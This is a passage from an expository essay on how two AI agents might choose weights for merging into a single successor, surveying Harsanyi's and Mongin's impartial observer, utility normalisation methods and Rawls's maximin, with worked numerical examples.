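Mongin infers an observer's probabilities by comparing two sets of preferences. The first set is about gambles with stated chances of being A or B, and it shows how the observer compares A's gains with B's. The second set is about outcomes for society, with no stated chances of being anyone. If A's gains matter more in the second set than in the first, the observer must think they are more likely to be A.

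Suppose that when the stated chances are even, the observer cares equally about raising A's utility by 0.1 and raising B's by 0.1. Without stated chances, it takes an increase of 0.15 for B to match an increase of 0.1 for A. If p is the observer's probability of being A, then 0.1p = 0.15(1 − p), so p is 0.6. The observer ranks outcomes by

0.6·u_A + 0.4·u_B.

The probabilities are now the merger weights. In the running example, this observer gives A 89% of the resources and B 11%, the same division they would get if they took their weights from a 60% chance of victory in war.

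An observer might base such a probability on how much power each agent has. Mongin sketches a version of the argument in which the observer uses the actual frequencies of the circumstances that shape preferences. If 60% of the world's computers pursued A's goal, an observer who expected to be a randomly chosen computer would assign a probability of 0.6 to being A. Another observer might assign the same probability because A would survive 60% of wars. Neither observer knows which agent they are, but their probabilities still depend on the balance of power, and Mongin's assumptions allow this.

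Mongin's version has an advantage over Harsanyi's because its weights are not arbitrary, though they are usually unequal. Harsanyi assumes that the observer has an equal chance of being either agent. We can then double B's utilities and halve B's weight without breaking any of his assumptions, so the weights of one half reflect an arbitrary choice of units. Mongin's gambles with stated chances fix the relative units of the two utility functions, which makes the observer's probabilities unique.

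A and B could require an equal chance because they want equal treatment. The economist Edi Karni does something like this in a 1998 version of the theorem, which includes an axiom giving everyone the same probability. Mongin doesn't object to equal treatment, but points out that assuming it leaves the argument with little to prove. Two AIs that already accepted equal treatment and had a common unit could write equal weights into their contract without imagining an observer.

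### Utility and well-being

Harsanyi presented the impartial observer theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, which traditionally tells us to maximise total well-being. Sen objected that VNM utility might not measure well-being, and judged that the theorem concerns utilitarianism only "in a rather limited sense" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). Fleurbaey and Mongin write that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

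The objection starts from the fact that VNM numbers summarise preferences among gambles. If we cube all of an agent's expected utilities, the new numbers rank every gamble in the same order. They lose the convenient property that a gamble's number is the average of its prizes' numbers, but Sen saw no reason why a measure of well-being should have that property. If well-being is the cube of VNM utility, an observer who adds up VNM utilities is adding up the cube roots of people's well-being.

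Weymark stated the objection formally in 1991, and the economist John Roemer later illustrated it in a chapter of Fleurbaey and colleagues' book. Suppose Alicia's well-being is the square root of any sum of money she gets for certain. When she faces a gamble, her well-being is the square root of the expected sum, perhaps because gambling cheers her up. She wants as much well-being as possible, so she always picks the gamble with the highest expected sum. Money itself can therefore serve as her VNM utility, and the same is true of Bogdan, who is exactly like her.

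Suppose Alicia and Bogdan have $100 to divide. An observer who gives equal weight to their VNM utilities adds up the dollars and is indifferent among all divisions. But their average well-being is 5 if one of them gets everything and about 7.1 if they share equally, so a utilitarian would choose the even split. Likewise, in the running example, if A's well-being were √x but its preferences among gambles were still linear, an even split would produce more total well-being than giving A three quarters.

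Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, replies that the objection assumes too much about the word "well-being". We may know that one life is better than another without there being any fact about how much better it is. Similarly, the question of whether one cubic package is twice as big as another has no definite answer until we say whether we mean side length, surface area or volume. Physicists faced a similar choice with "mass", which in Newton's theory could have meant either of two quantities that relativity distinguishes, and modern textbooks simply pick one.

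On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to make "well-being" more precise by measuring it with VNM utility. Roemer stipulates that Alicia's well-being is the square root of her money, but Greaves doubts that ordinary talk about well-being settles such facts. Greaves reaches this conclusion only tentatively. If "well-being" already had a definite meaning that didn't match VNM utility, Harsanyi's conclusion would contradict utilitarianism.

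The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse defended Harsanyi in a different way, using measurement theory. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that they noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had missed, but he still doesn't think Harsanyi's utilitarian interpretation is justified.

Greaves's reply covers how to measure differences within one life, but not how to compare A's gains with B's. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

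The objection matters less for a merger than for utilitarianism as a moral theory, because A and B will judge the contract by their preferences among gambles, which VNM utilities describe. A paperclip maximiser may not have any well-being to measure. But if the agents wanted their successor to promote well-being for its own sake, they would need more than these preferences to build it.

### Accidents of birth and life chances

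Harsanyi's observer faces two kinds of chance. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, call them accidents of birth, which determine who the observer will be, and life chances, which determine what happens to the parties. Harsanyi treated the two as equivalent.

The difference matters for the reactor that only one agent can use. Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being A or B. If A gets the reactor outright, the observer has a 50% chance of getting it, by being A. The chance is also 50% if a coin toss decides, so the observer is indifferent between the two methods. Harsanyi used this idea in 1975 to answer Diamond's worry about fairness, saying that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given everyone an equal chance.

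But the lottery of birth is imaginary, while the coin toss would give B a real chance of getting the reactor. An observer who cares about this can follow a more general formula,

½·φ_A(U_A) + ½·φ_B(U_B).

U_A is A's expected utility, and φ_A is an increasing function that converts it into the observer's own valuation. U_B and φ_B are defined the same way for B. Grant and colleagues derive this formula by requiring each chooser to satisfy the independence condition only for the gambles that chooser faces, which are chances over identity for the observer and chances over outcomes for each party.

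They also prove that the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth exactly when both functions are concave, meaning they never get steeper as utility rises. This holds as long as no available option is better for one party without being worse for another. If the observer is indifferent between the two kinds of chance, the functions are straight lines, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

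Suppose both functions are square roots. Giving A the reactor outright is then worth 0.5 to the observer, and tossing a coin for it is worth 0.71. In the running example, this observer would give A 69% of the resources instead of 75%. A and B could get that division from an ordinary successor with weights of about 0.47 and 0.53.

The agents would be wise to use the observer only to choose the weights, because a successor that itself ranked gambles by the square-root formula would violate the independence axiom.

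The functions can also differ between parties. If A is more comfortable with risk than B, the observer might rather face a coin toss as A than as B, even when the possible results are equally good for both. Harsanyi's observer can't have that preference. Concern about risk can work against fairness. If the parties hated uncertainty and the observer hardly minded it, the observer might prefer to let birth decide everyone's outcome, so that nobody faced the risk during their life. A and B might therefore agree on equal chances of being each agent but still disagree about the weights, because they disagree about which kinds of chance matter.

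### How far the argument gets

Mongin concludes that the impartial observer theorem can't fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality, even if we grant its technical assumptions. If we start from preferences, different observers can reach different formulas, and the weights depend on each observer's probabilities. Harsanyi could instead start from amounts of utility that every informed observer would estimate the same way. The observers would then agree, but they would probably use actual frequencies as their probabilities, so the weights would again be unequal. We would also need a new reason to maximise expected utility, because the VNM theorem starts from preferences. Mongin thinks the result would be a philosophical argument and no longer a theorem.

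Mongin thinks the version with subjective probabilities does prove that an observer who meets its conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum, where the weights are the observer's probabilities of being each party. This result gives equal weights only if A and B agree that they are equally likely to be either agent. Mongin, like Rawls, finds no objective grounds for that assumption.

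## Equal weights need a common unit of utility

Suppose A and B accept the impartial observer's equal chance of being either agent and write equal weights into their contract. They still haven't settled how to divide the resources, because the units of each agent's utility are arbitrary. Doubling B's utilities, as before, cuts A's share from 75% to nothing.

More generally, if we multiply B's utilities by k, the successor maximises x + k√(1 − x), and A's share is

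1 − k²/4

for any k up to 2, and zero after that. So every division that gives B anything at all is an equal-weight division in some unit.

Rawls's rule has the same problem. In the running example, maximin picks the division that makes the two utilities equal. In the original units, this means x = √(1 − x), and A gets 62%. If we double B's utilities, the condition becomes x = 2√(1 − x), and A gets 83%.

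| B's utilities multiplied by | A's share under the equal-weight sum | A's share under maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 39% |
| 1 | 75% | 62% |
| 2 | 0% | 83% |

The choice of unit biases the two rules in opposite directions. If B's utilities are expressed in larger numbers, a successor that maximizes the sum gives B more resources, because each resource given to B adds more to the total. Under maximin, B gets less, because it needs fewer resources to reach a given utility. If B could choose its own unit, it would therefore want large numbers when the successor maximizes the sum and small ones when it follows maximin.

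Unlike the sum, maximin also needs a common zero. If we add 5 to all of B's utilities, A is always worse off than B, so maximin gives A everything.

If the successor maximises a sum, its choices don't reveal which unit its designers had in mind. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, proves that this problem is specific to the pure sum. If the objective combines average utility with even a small weight on the lowest utility, we can work out the units from the successor's choices, because its trade-offs change abruptly where the two agents' utilities are equal. But this only lets an outsider recover a comparison between A and B that the designers had already made.

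### Making the best and worst outcomes equal

A normalisation is a rule that fixes the unit of each agent's utility and, if necessary, the zero. The simplest is range normalisation, which assigns 0 to each agent's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Relative utilitarianism adds up the resulting utilities with equal weights. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived this rule from weakened versions of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. The main requirement they dropped was that the group's ranking ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another.

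There is a good reason to give that up. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example in which one of five kindergarten children is fatally ill. Under one option, the other four children get 1,001 toys each and the sick child dies. Under the other, they get 1,000 each and the sick child is cured. Four of the five prefer the first option, so it seems to win if we look only at how each child ranks the two. To see that the four barely care about the extra toy, we have to compare it with something else, such as their own deaths. Range normalisation uses the best and worst outcomes for this comparison.

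In the running example, both agents' utilities run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation changes nothing and A gets 75%. But this depends on which outcomes we count. Suppose the successor could also use the resources to make something B hates, which would give B a utility of −1. B's utilities now run from −1 to 1, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 halves the differences between them. A's share rises to 94%, and B loses three quarters of its share, even though neither agent would ever choose the added outcome.

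Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* looks for a compromise among agents that cannot communicate but reason so similarly that each can expect the others to adopt the same one. Harsanyi proposed dropping the weights and comparing utilities directly. Oesterheld calls this "merely passing the buck", because the agents must then choose a common scale instead of weights. He also objects to range normalisation, which gives every agent's utilities the same minimum and maximum, because it can leave some parties worse off than if they had made no deal.

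One example is a compromise between a millionaire and a beggar who want different things. If both sets of preferences count equally, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets little in return.

The problem can also arise between equally powerful agents. One agent might care almost exclusively about a state of the world that it can rarely bring about, while another only divides outcomes into good and bad. Most decisions affect the chance of a good outcome, so a typical decision might change the second agent's utility by 0.3 and the first agent's by only 0.01. A successor that adds their utilities will side with the second agent nearly every time, so the first may have no reason to join.

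Similarly, suppose A and B would otherwise fight for everything, and B has a 60% chance of winning. If the fight wastes nothing, B expects a utility of 0.6 from it and only 0.5 from the range-normalised merger, so B will fight. If the odds are even, B expects 0.5 either way, and all the benefit of merging goes to A.

Range normalisation also can't be applied to an agent with unbounded utilities, since no choice of unit will fit them between 0 and 1.

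### Giving each agent an equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord study a problem with the same mathematics. A person who is unsure which moral theory is true wants to weigh the theories by how likely each is, but the theories measure value in different units. They aim to give theories an equal say, meaning that theories the person finds equally likely should equally influence what the person does.

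Range normalisation does badly at this. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. So Sophie should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%. A theory that sorts nearly every act into one of two categories has its whole scale at stake in ordinary decisions, just like the agent that only cares whether outcomes are good or bad.

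MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which Cotton-Barratt proposed in 2013. It divides each agent's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far options typically lie from the average. An agent that gives every option one of two utilities has a large standard deviation relative to its range, so this rule shrinks its utilities more than those of an agent that rates only a few options as extremely good or bad.

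To calculate a standard deviation, we need to know how much each option counts. If every division in the running example counts equally, x is uniform between 0 and 1. A's utility, x, then has a variance of 1/12, and B's, √(1 − x), has a variance of 1/18. Multiplying B's utilities by √1.5, or about 1.22, relative to A's equalises the standard deviations. The formula above then gives A a share of 1 − 1.5/4, or 62.5%.

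Other statistics give other answers. When Sen criticised range normalisation, he pointed out that one could just as symmetrically assign 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to the sum of their utilities from all the options. If everyone has the same number of options, this amounts to equalising the distance from the worst option to the average one. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why we shouldn't equalise the distance from the average to the best instead. With x uniform, the various rules would divide the resources like this:

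| What the rule makes equal for A and B | A's share |
|---|---|
| Distance from average to best | 44% |
| Average distance from the median option | 59% |
| Average difference between two random options | 61% |
| Standard deviation | 62.5% |
| Distance from worst to best | 75% |
| Distance from worst to average | 86% |

The rules at the top and bottom of the table face a fairly good objection. Suppose that on one theory most options are fine and a few are terrible, and that a second theory is its exact reverse, so that most options are poor and a few are wonderful. It is hard to see why either theory should have more influence than the other, but both rules favour one of them.

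The other four pass that test, and MacAskill and colleagues give two formal arguments for choosing among them. One is geometric. With two options, we can plot any utility function as a point on a plane, using its values for the options as coordinates. The points on the diagonal are functions that value both options equally, and an agent with such a function has no influence on the choice. So we might measure an agent's influence by how far its function lies from the diagonal. The straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the function's values, and the same is true with any finite number of options.

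But there are other ways to measure distance. Adding up the gaps along each coordinate gives the rule based on the median, while taking only the largest gap gives range normalisation. Whether A gets 59%, 62.5% or 75% therefore depends on which metric we choose. The paper concedes that "mathematical taste" might favour any of the three, though it describes straight-line distance as the most natural.

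The other argument is about voting power. Suppose we know nothing yet about how confidence will be spread over the theories, and we make one theory very slightly more credible. If equal voting power means an equal chance that this changes the decision, we should equalise the average difference in value between two random options. If we also count how much better the new decision is according to that theory, we should equalise the variance. The second version seems better, since an agent cares about more than how often it gets its way. Variance normalisation is also the only rule that both arguments can support.

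Its weak point is the need to count options. If we space the divisions evenly by B's utility instead of by resources, the list contains more divisions in which B gets a small share. The same calculation then gives A 73% instead of 62.5%, although the possible divisions are the same. MacAskill and colleagues suggest using the decision-maker's prior beliefs about which options will come up. Two agents may have different priors, but they reply that combining preferences coherently requires a single set of beliefs anyway. That is true of a planner, but A and B would first have to agree on those beliefs.

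Stuart Armstrong, who worked with the three on this problem, is less impressed by variance normalisation. His *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares five normalisations and finds that adding an exact copy of an existing option can change the result under all of them except range normalisation. Variance normalisation also gives different answers depending on whether we distinguish situations that differ only in a detail nobody cares about, such as a proposal's ink colour. Range normalisation is the crudest of the five but has the best formal properties. Under all five, an agent can sometimes do better by reporting a false utility function.

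### Making the gains equal

Oesterheld proposes choosing the weights so that every party expects to gain the same amount from the compromise. For A and B, this means comparing the merger with the disagreement point, which is what each would get without one. If those utilities are d_A and d_B, the weights must lead to a division in which

u_A − d_A = u_B − d_B.

Suppose the alternative is an even fight that wastes nothing, so both agents start from a utility of 0.5. Both then gain the same utility, about 0.12, when A gets 62% of the resources. Weights of 0.45 on A and 0.55 on B produce this division. It is also the maximin division, but only because both agents start from the same utility.

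This rule also compares A's utility with B's, as Oesterheld acknowledges, but a mistake in the units does less harm. Doubling B's numbers moves A's share from 62% to 66%, whereas under equal weights it moved A's share from 75% to zero. Rescaling changes how the agents share the benefit of merging, but it cannot push A's share below 50% or above 75%, because beyond those limits one agent would lose by merging while the other gained.

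The drawback is that the agents' relative power affects the result again. If A has a 60% chance of winning the fight, equal gains give it 72% of the resources. Harsanyi's observer would ignore those odds. Oesterheld even suggests that gains should perhaps be proportional to the resources each value system contributes, because otherwise an agent whose goal is already well represented has little reason to join.

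Equal gains may also be impossible. Oesterheld gives an example in which several agents own strawberry and vanilla cake and value the flavours at different fixed rates. Unless there is an exact tie, any choice of weights gives each flavour entirely to one agent, so at least one agent gets no cake. Oesterheld suspects that the rule works only if small changes in the weights lead to small changes in what each party expects. This condition fails on a straight frontier, where a small change in the weights can move the whole prize from one agent to the other. A and B could still equalise their gains there if they chose the weights by lottery.

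### Looking for a unit outside both agents

In 1957 the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained that there seemed to be no "outside thing" against which to measure two people's utilities. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out what such a thing would have to be. They start from the familiar case in which an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person, whatever else they have. We can then measure that person's utility in dollars, and if the same is true of everyone, dollars are a common unit.

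They replace the dollar with any change that we can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences and make in larger or smaller amounts. Write φ_t(p) for what we get by applying t units of the change to a situation p. The change is a common unit if

u_i(φ_t(p)) = u_i(p) + t

for every party i and every amount t that is possible.

When the parties have VNM preferences, the change can be a shift in probabilities. Suppose again that the successor can destroy resources. Moving one percentage point of probability from "everything is destroyed" to "A and B draw fairly for everything" raises both agents' utilities by the same amount in the original 0-to-1 numbers. If we use this shift as the unit of utility, those numbers need no rescaling, and the equal-weight sum gives A 75%.

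But we could have chosen a draw that gives A a 60% chance. The shift would then raise A's utility 1.5 times as much as B's. To make it count as one unit for both, we have to multiply B's utilities by 1.5 relative to A's. Oddly, A's share then falls to 44% because we chose a unit that A values more.

Caradonna and Raines use this idea to show that three well-known rules are the same rule with different units:

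- **Harsanyi's weighted sum.** The unit is any fixed shift of probability that all parties welcome. Different shifts give different weights, which is why the aggregation theorem leaves them open.
- **Relative utilitarianism.** The shift goes from the worst outcome to the best. The prizes here are sums of money, so everyone agrees which outcomes those are.
- **The Nash product**, which multiplies the parties' gains over a worst outcome. The change raises the probability of everything except the worst outcome by the same proportion. Utilities measured this way are logarithms, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original numbers.

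If the group's preferences are varied enough, these units and mixtures of them are the only possible ones. Caradonna and Raines also prove that a group whose parties' utilities share a unit must add them with equal weights if it respects unanimity, treats the parties alike, ignores irrelevant alternatives and uses only comparisons that the unit justifies.

This answers the complaint that there is nothing to add up, but it doesn't tell A and B which unit to use. Each unit yields its own consistent sum, and Caradonna and Raines say that choosing a unit requires further economic or normative considerations. They also don't claim that their utilities measure how satisfied anyone is.

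A common unit has to be a change that every party welcomes, and sometimes no such change exists. If A's utility is x, B's is 1 − x and nothing can be destroyed, any change that raises one agent's utility lowers the other's. Two AIs that want the same matter for different products could be in this position. To compare their utilities this way, they would need some outcome that both dislike, such as a destructive war.

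### Deriving equal weights from axioms

Peitler and Schlag start from Harsanyi's weighted sum, with positive weights, and add conditions until only one set of weights is left. Two of these conditions are mainly responsible for making the weights equal.

One is anonymity, which requires that the successor would rank the options the same way if A and B swapped preferences. Unlike d'Aspremont and Mongin's version, this one swaps preferences instead of utility numbers, so it doesn't assume a common unit.

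The other condition is that adding or removing an option must not change how the successor ranks the rest if each agent regards that option as exactly as good as some gamble among the others. Peitler and Schlag introduce this as a weaker form of Arrow's implicit assumption that the menu of available options never matters. They also keep Arrow's rule that preferences about unavailable options are irrelevant.

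For A and B, the argument starts with a menu of two options, "A gets everything" and "B gets everything". Suppose the successor preferred the first. By anonymity, it would still prefer the first if the agents swapped preferences. But the swapped situation is the same as the original with the labels of the two options exchanged, and the other axioms imply that labels don't matter here. The successor would therefore also have to prefer the second option, which is a contradiction, so it must be indifferent between the two.

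Suppose all the other divisions are added to the menu. A and B each regard every one of them as equal to some gamble between everything and nothing. The menu condition requires the successor to remain indifferent between the two extremes, so its utility for A having everything must equal its utility for B having everything. The successor therefore gives equal weight to A's and B's utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1, and A gets 75%.

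Anonymity makes the two extremes equally good when they are the only options, and under the menu condition, adding options between them cannot change this. The menu condition thus assumes much of the conclusion. Someone who favours variance normalisation would reject it, because adding options between the extremes changes the standard deviations. The condition is reasonable, but an agent that doubted whether the extremes should set the scale would also doubt the condition.

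Peitler and Schlag also prove a second theorem, in which the menu never matters but preferences about unavailable options sometimes do. It scales each agent's utilities from 0 to 1 over all possible outcomes instead of only the available ones. For bargaining, they recommend the version that uses the menu, limited to outcomes that leave nobody worse off than no deal. If no deal means an even fight between A and B, only divisions that give A between 50% and 75% remain. When each agent's utilities are scaled from 0 to 1 over that range, the division with the highest total gives A 64%.

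This answers the main objection to range normalisation, since neither agent can lose by signing. The outcome that B hates is also excluded, because it is worse for B than fighting. But the agents should scale their utilities only once, when they sign. MacAskill and colleagues show that any statistical method that rescales utilities for every decision can produce cyclic choices, with P chosen over Q, Q over R and R over P.

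### Whether any unit is neutral

A and B need a convention for comparing their units that neither has rigged, but they don't have to believe that the units are really equal. MacAskill and colleagues point out that one can use a normalisation to reach an equitable agreement, even if there is no fact about how the parties' utilities compare.

Range and variance normalisation both look like candidates, because we can state either rule without mentioning paperclips, thumbtacks or who is stronger. But one gives A 75% and the other 62.5%, and a veil of ignorance doesn't help us choose between them. An agent that didn't know whether it was A or B would want to compare its average utility under the two divisions, and it can't take an average without a common unit. In 0-to-1 units, the averages are 0.625 for the range-normalised division and 0.619 for the variance-normalised one. In units that equalise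 the variances, the variance-normalised division has the higher average, because each rule maximises the sum of utilities in its own units. An observer with extended preferences would have their own unit, but other observers could have different ones.

So none of these rules is neutral, and choosing a rule is largely the same as choosing the weights. In terms of the original numbers, variance normalisation is just a weight of 0.45 on A and 0.55 on B. Framing the choice as one between rules is still somewhat useful when agents don't yet know each other's utility functions. They can discuss whether duplicate options should matter, or whether an outcome nobody would choose should affect the division, without knowing whom the answer will favour. Once they know the functions, A can work out that it should argue for range normalisation, and B for variance normalisation.

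If A and B had to choose a rule, equal gains or Peitler and Schlag's bargaining rule would be safest, because neither would leave one of them wishing it had refused. When the alternative is an even fight, the two rules differ by only about two percentage points. But both start from what each agent could expect without a deal, so the contract would depend on the balance of power, which the observer's veil was meant to exclude.

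## Rawls's maximin and difference principle, applied to merger weights

Both equal gains and Peitler and Schlag's bargaining rule reward the agent that would do better in a fight. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) objects to agreements of this kind: "to each according to his threat advantage is not a principle of justice". Like Harsanyi, Rawls puts the choosers behind a veil that hides their power. But Rawls's veil also hides their goals, so they have to compare resources instead of utilities.

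### The original position

Rawls wanted principles for the basic structure of a society, which includes its constitution, its economic system and the family. The original position is an imagined situation in which parties agree on these principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* compares the parties to trustees, each trying to do as well as possible for the person they represent. They take no interest in one another's success, and they feel no envy, so none would accept less just to stop others having more. They must agree unanimously and permanently on one conception of justice from a list that includes several versions of utilitarianism.

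The veil of ignorance hides each party's class, race, sex, talents, goals and psychological traits, as well as the history and wealth of their society. The parties still know general facts about economics, psychology and biology. Because they all have the same information and reason in the same way, they have nothing to bargain over, and an argument that convinces one convinces them all. Rawls says we can therefore treat the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random.

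The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rawls's veil thick and Harsanyi's thin, because Harsanyi's observer still knows what everyone wants. Rawls thought that principles chosen behind a thin veil would reflect the faults in people's existing desires, such as racial prejudices acquired in a segregated society. Suppose A wants resources but also wants B's goal to fail. Harsanyi's observer would count both desires as part of A's utility. Behind a thick veil, A's and B's representatives wouldn't know about either desire when they settled the terms of the merger.

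They would still need a way to tell a good result from a bad one. Rawls's parties compare primary goods, which any rational person would want whatever else they wanted. The social primary goods are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. In a merger, the closest equivalents are probably matter, energy and computing power, which would help with almost any goal.

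Rawls also withholds probabilities from the parties, including Harsanyi's equal chance, because they know so little about their society that they can't list the possibilities. They also have to justify their choice to others, especially their descendants, and a guess about probabilities would be a poor justification. In a merger of two agents, ignorance is a weaker reason for withholding probabilities, because the parties can list the two positions. The need to justify the choice might still be a good reason.

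### The two principles

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles:

1. Everyone has an equal right to the most extensive basic liberties that are compatible with the same liberties for others. Examples are freedom of speech, freedom of conscience and the right to vote.
2. Social and economic inequalities must be to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged. They must also come with positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

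The requirement about the least advantaged is called the difference principle. Shenoy and Martin (1983) explain in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice* that liberty takes priority over fair opportunity, which takes priority over the difference principle. So except in extreme conditions, a society can't take away some people's right to vote to make everyone richer. The difference principle is used only to choose among arrangements that already meet the other requirements.

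The parties reach the difference principle in two steps. First, they start from equality, because nobody behind the veil can expect more than an equal share of primary goods and nobody has a reason to accept less. Second, they allow inequalities that leave everyone with more, since parties who feel no envy have no reason to refuse them. Higher pay for some jobs, for example, might make the economy more productive. Those who gain least have a kind of veto, so any inequality has to be justifiable to them.

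This helps A and B less than it helps a society. The requirements of liberty and fair opportunity have little to regulate in a merger, because A and B stop existing as separate agents and their successor holds every position. The difference principle has an obvious counterpart, but applying it to a merger is an extrapolation. Rawls says it isn't meant for distributing goods among particular, known people, and dividing resources between a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI looks a lot like that.

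### Three things called maximin

Maximin is first of all a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Rawls illustrates it with three decisions, each with three possible results. The last column, added here, shows the average result if all three are equally likely.

| Decision | Possible results | Worst result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −$700, $800, $1,200 | −$700 | $433 |
| Second | −$800, $700, $1,400 | −$800 | $433 |
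| Third | $500, $600, $800 | $500 | $633 |

Maximin picks the third decision because it has the best worst result. If the three results are equally likely, it also has the highest average. If instead the last result in each row has an 80% chance and the other two have 10% each, the second decision averages $1,110 and the third only $750. Maximin still picks the third because it ignores probabilities.

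Maximin can also be a social objective, under which one outcome is better than another if the worst-off party has a higher utility. This objective doesn't require uncertainty, since a planner who knew who everyone was could adopt it out of concern for the worst-off.

The difference principle also maximises a minimum, but the minimum is an amount of primary goods. It applies to institutions and compares the lifetime prospects of representative members of social groups.

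In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) warned that maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty and maximin as a standard of fairness are "two very different things". He avoids calling the difference principle "maximin" in *A Theory of Justice*, partly because the name might suggest that the argument depends on an extreme fear of risk. Fleurbaey and colleagues use the name anyway because it is more standard and easier to understand.

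Maximin doesn't directly imply the difference principle. Rawls defends maximin only for choices in which the other options could end in disaster. Pure utilitarianism could end in disaster, but a society could guard against this by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, and then maximise average utility above that minimum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later said that maximin reasoning alone can't justify choosing the difference principle over this kind of compromise. His main argument against the compromise appeals to reciprocity, because under the difference principle the better off never gain at the expense of the worse off.

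A and B could write a similar compromise into their contract, perhaps guaranteeing each goal a fifth of the resources and otherwise adding the two utilities with equal weights. In the running example, B would get its usual quarter, so the guarantee would never take effect. A cautious representative who mainly wanted to avoid ending up with nothing might be satisfied with this compromise.

### Maximin over utilities

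Maximin makes the two utilities equal in the running example, because from any other division the successor could raise the smaller one by moving resources to the worse-off agent. In the original units,

x = √(1 − x), so x² + x − 1 = 0 and x = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

A gets 61.8% of the resources and B gets 38.2%, and each has a utility of 0.618. We find the weights that produce this division by setting (1 − w)/(2w) equal to 0.618, which gives w = 1/√5, or about 0.447 on A and 0.553 on B. As before, these figures depend on the unit and zero of each utility function.

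Compared with equal weights, maximin raises B's utility from 0.5 to 0.618 and lowers A's from 0.75 to 0.618. The average falls slightly, from 0.625 to 0.618. But maximin doesn't always favour B. An even split of the resources gives A a utility of 0.5 and B 0.71, so under maximin it ties with the equal-weight division, where the lower utility is also 0.5.

This calculation combines Rawls's maximin rule with Harsanyi's thin veil. Behind a thick veil, nobody would know that B's utility was the square root of its share, so nobody could work out that A should get 61.8%.

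### Comparing resources instead

A difference principle for mergers would compare the agents' holdings, meaning the resources that the successor devotes to each goal. If there is one fixed unit to divide, any uneven split leaves one goal with less than half, so the principle gives each goal half. Weights of about 0.414 on A and 0.586 on B would produce this division.

Which agent counts as worse off depends on whether they are compared by resources or by utility. When the resources are split evenly, A has the lower utility. When A has 61.8% of the resources, the utilities are equal but B has fewer resources.

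Rawls compared people by their means for a practical reason: people can agree more easily on how much income someone has than on how satisfied that person is. To apply the difference principle, we also only have to identify the worst-off position and ask what someone in it would prefer, without adding up gains and losses. Comparing A and B by their means avoids the need for a common unit of utility, because doubling B's utilities doesn't change what B holds. If they had several kinds of resources to divide, they would still need an index to compare different bundles. Rawls suggests basing it on the combination that the worst off would choose.

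There is also a moral reason. Rawls thought that people could adjust their aims to their circumstances, and that institutions shouldn't measure how much satisfaction people get from their shares. On this view, A can't claim extra resources just because its goal takes more of them to satisfy.

The agents would depart from an even split only if inequality enlarged the smaller holding. Suppose A knows how to extract more resources from the same territory, but will share its methods only in return for a larger holding. The two might then have these contracts to choose from:

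| Contract | A's holding | B's holding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shares nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A shares some methods | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| A shares every method | 1.45 | 0.55 | 2.00 |

The difference principle picks the second contract because it gives B the most. The third produces the most resources, and both agents would prefer it to an even split, but Rawls would consider it unjust because B would do better if A got less.

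In a society, inequality can keep giving people a reason to be productive. After a merger, A no longer exists separately and cannot be motivated, and the successor will use A's methods for whatever objective it has. Unequal holdings can therefore serve as an incentive only before the merger, to get A to reveal what it knows. Even then, A's demand for a larger holding in return comes close to the threat advantage that Rawls wanted to exclude.

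Harsanyi objected to maximin partly because he feared that maximin policies would redistribute so much that they might start a civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that economists have often used maximin to study taxation without reaching extreme conclusions, because incentives protect the rich "better than an army". A successor doesn't have to preserve anyone's incentive to work, so A wouldn't have that protection.

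### Fixed weights or a built-in minimum

A and B could use maximin once, to choose their weights, and then build a successor that maximises 0.447·u_A + 0.553·u_B. Or they could build a successor that always maximises the smaller of the two utilities. In the original example both successors divide the resources the same way, but they behave differently under uncertainty.

Suppose the amount of resources is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, so the average is still 1. Each agent's utility still depends on the amount it receives, but can now exceed 1. The successor with fixed weights gives B 0.382 in both cases and A the rest. The other successor learns the amount of resources first and then makes the utilities equal.

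| Successor | Utilities if there is 0.5 | Utilities if there is 1.5 | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | A 0.118, B 0.618 | A 1.118, B 0.618 | 0.618 each |
| Built-in minimum | 0.366 each | 0.823 each | 0.594 each |

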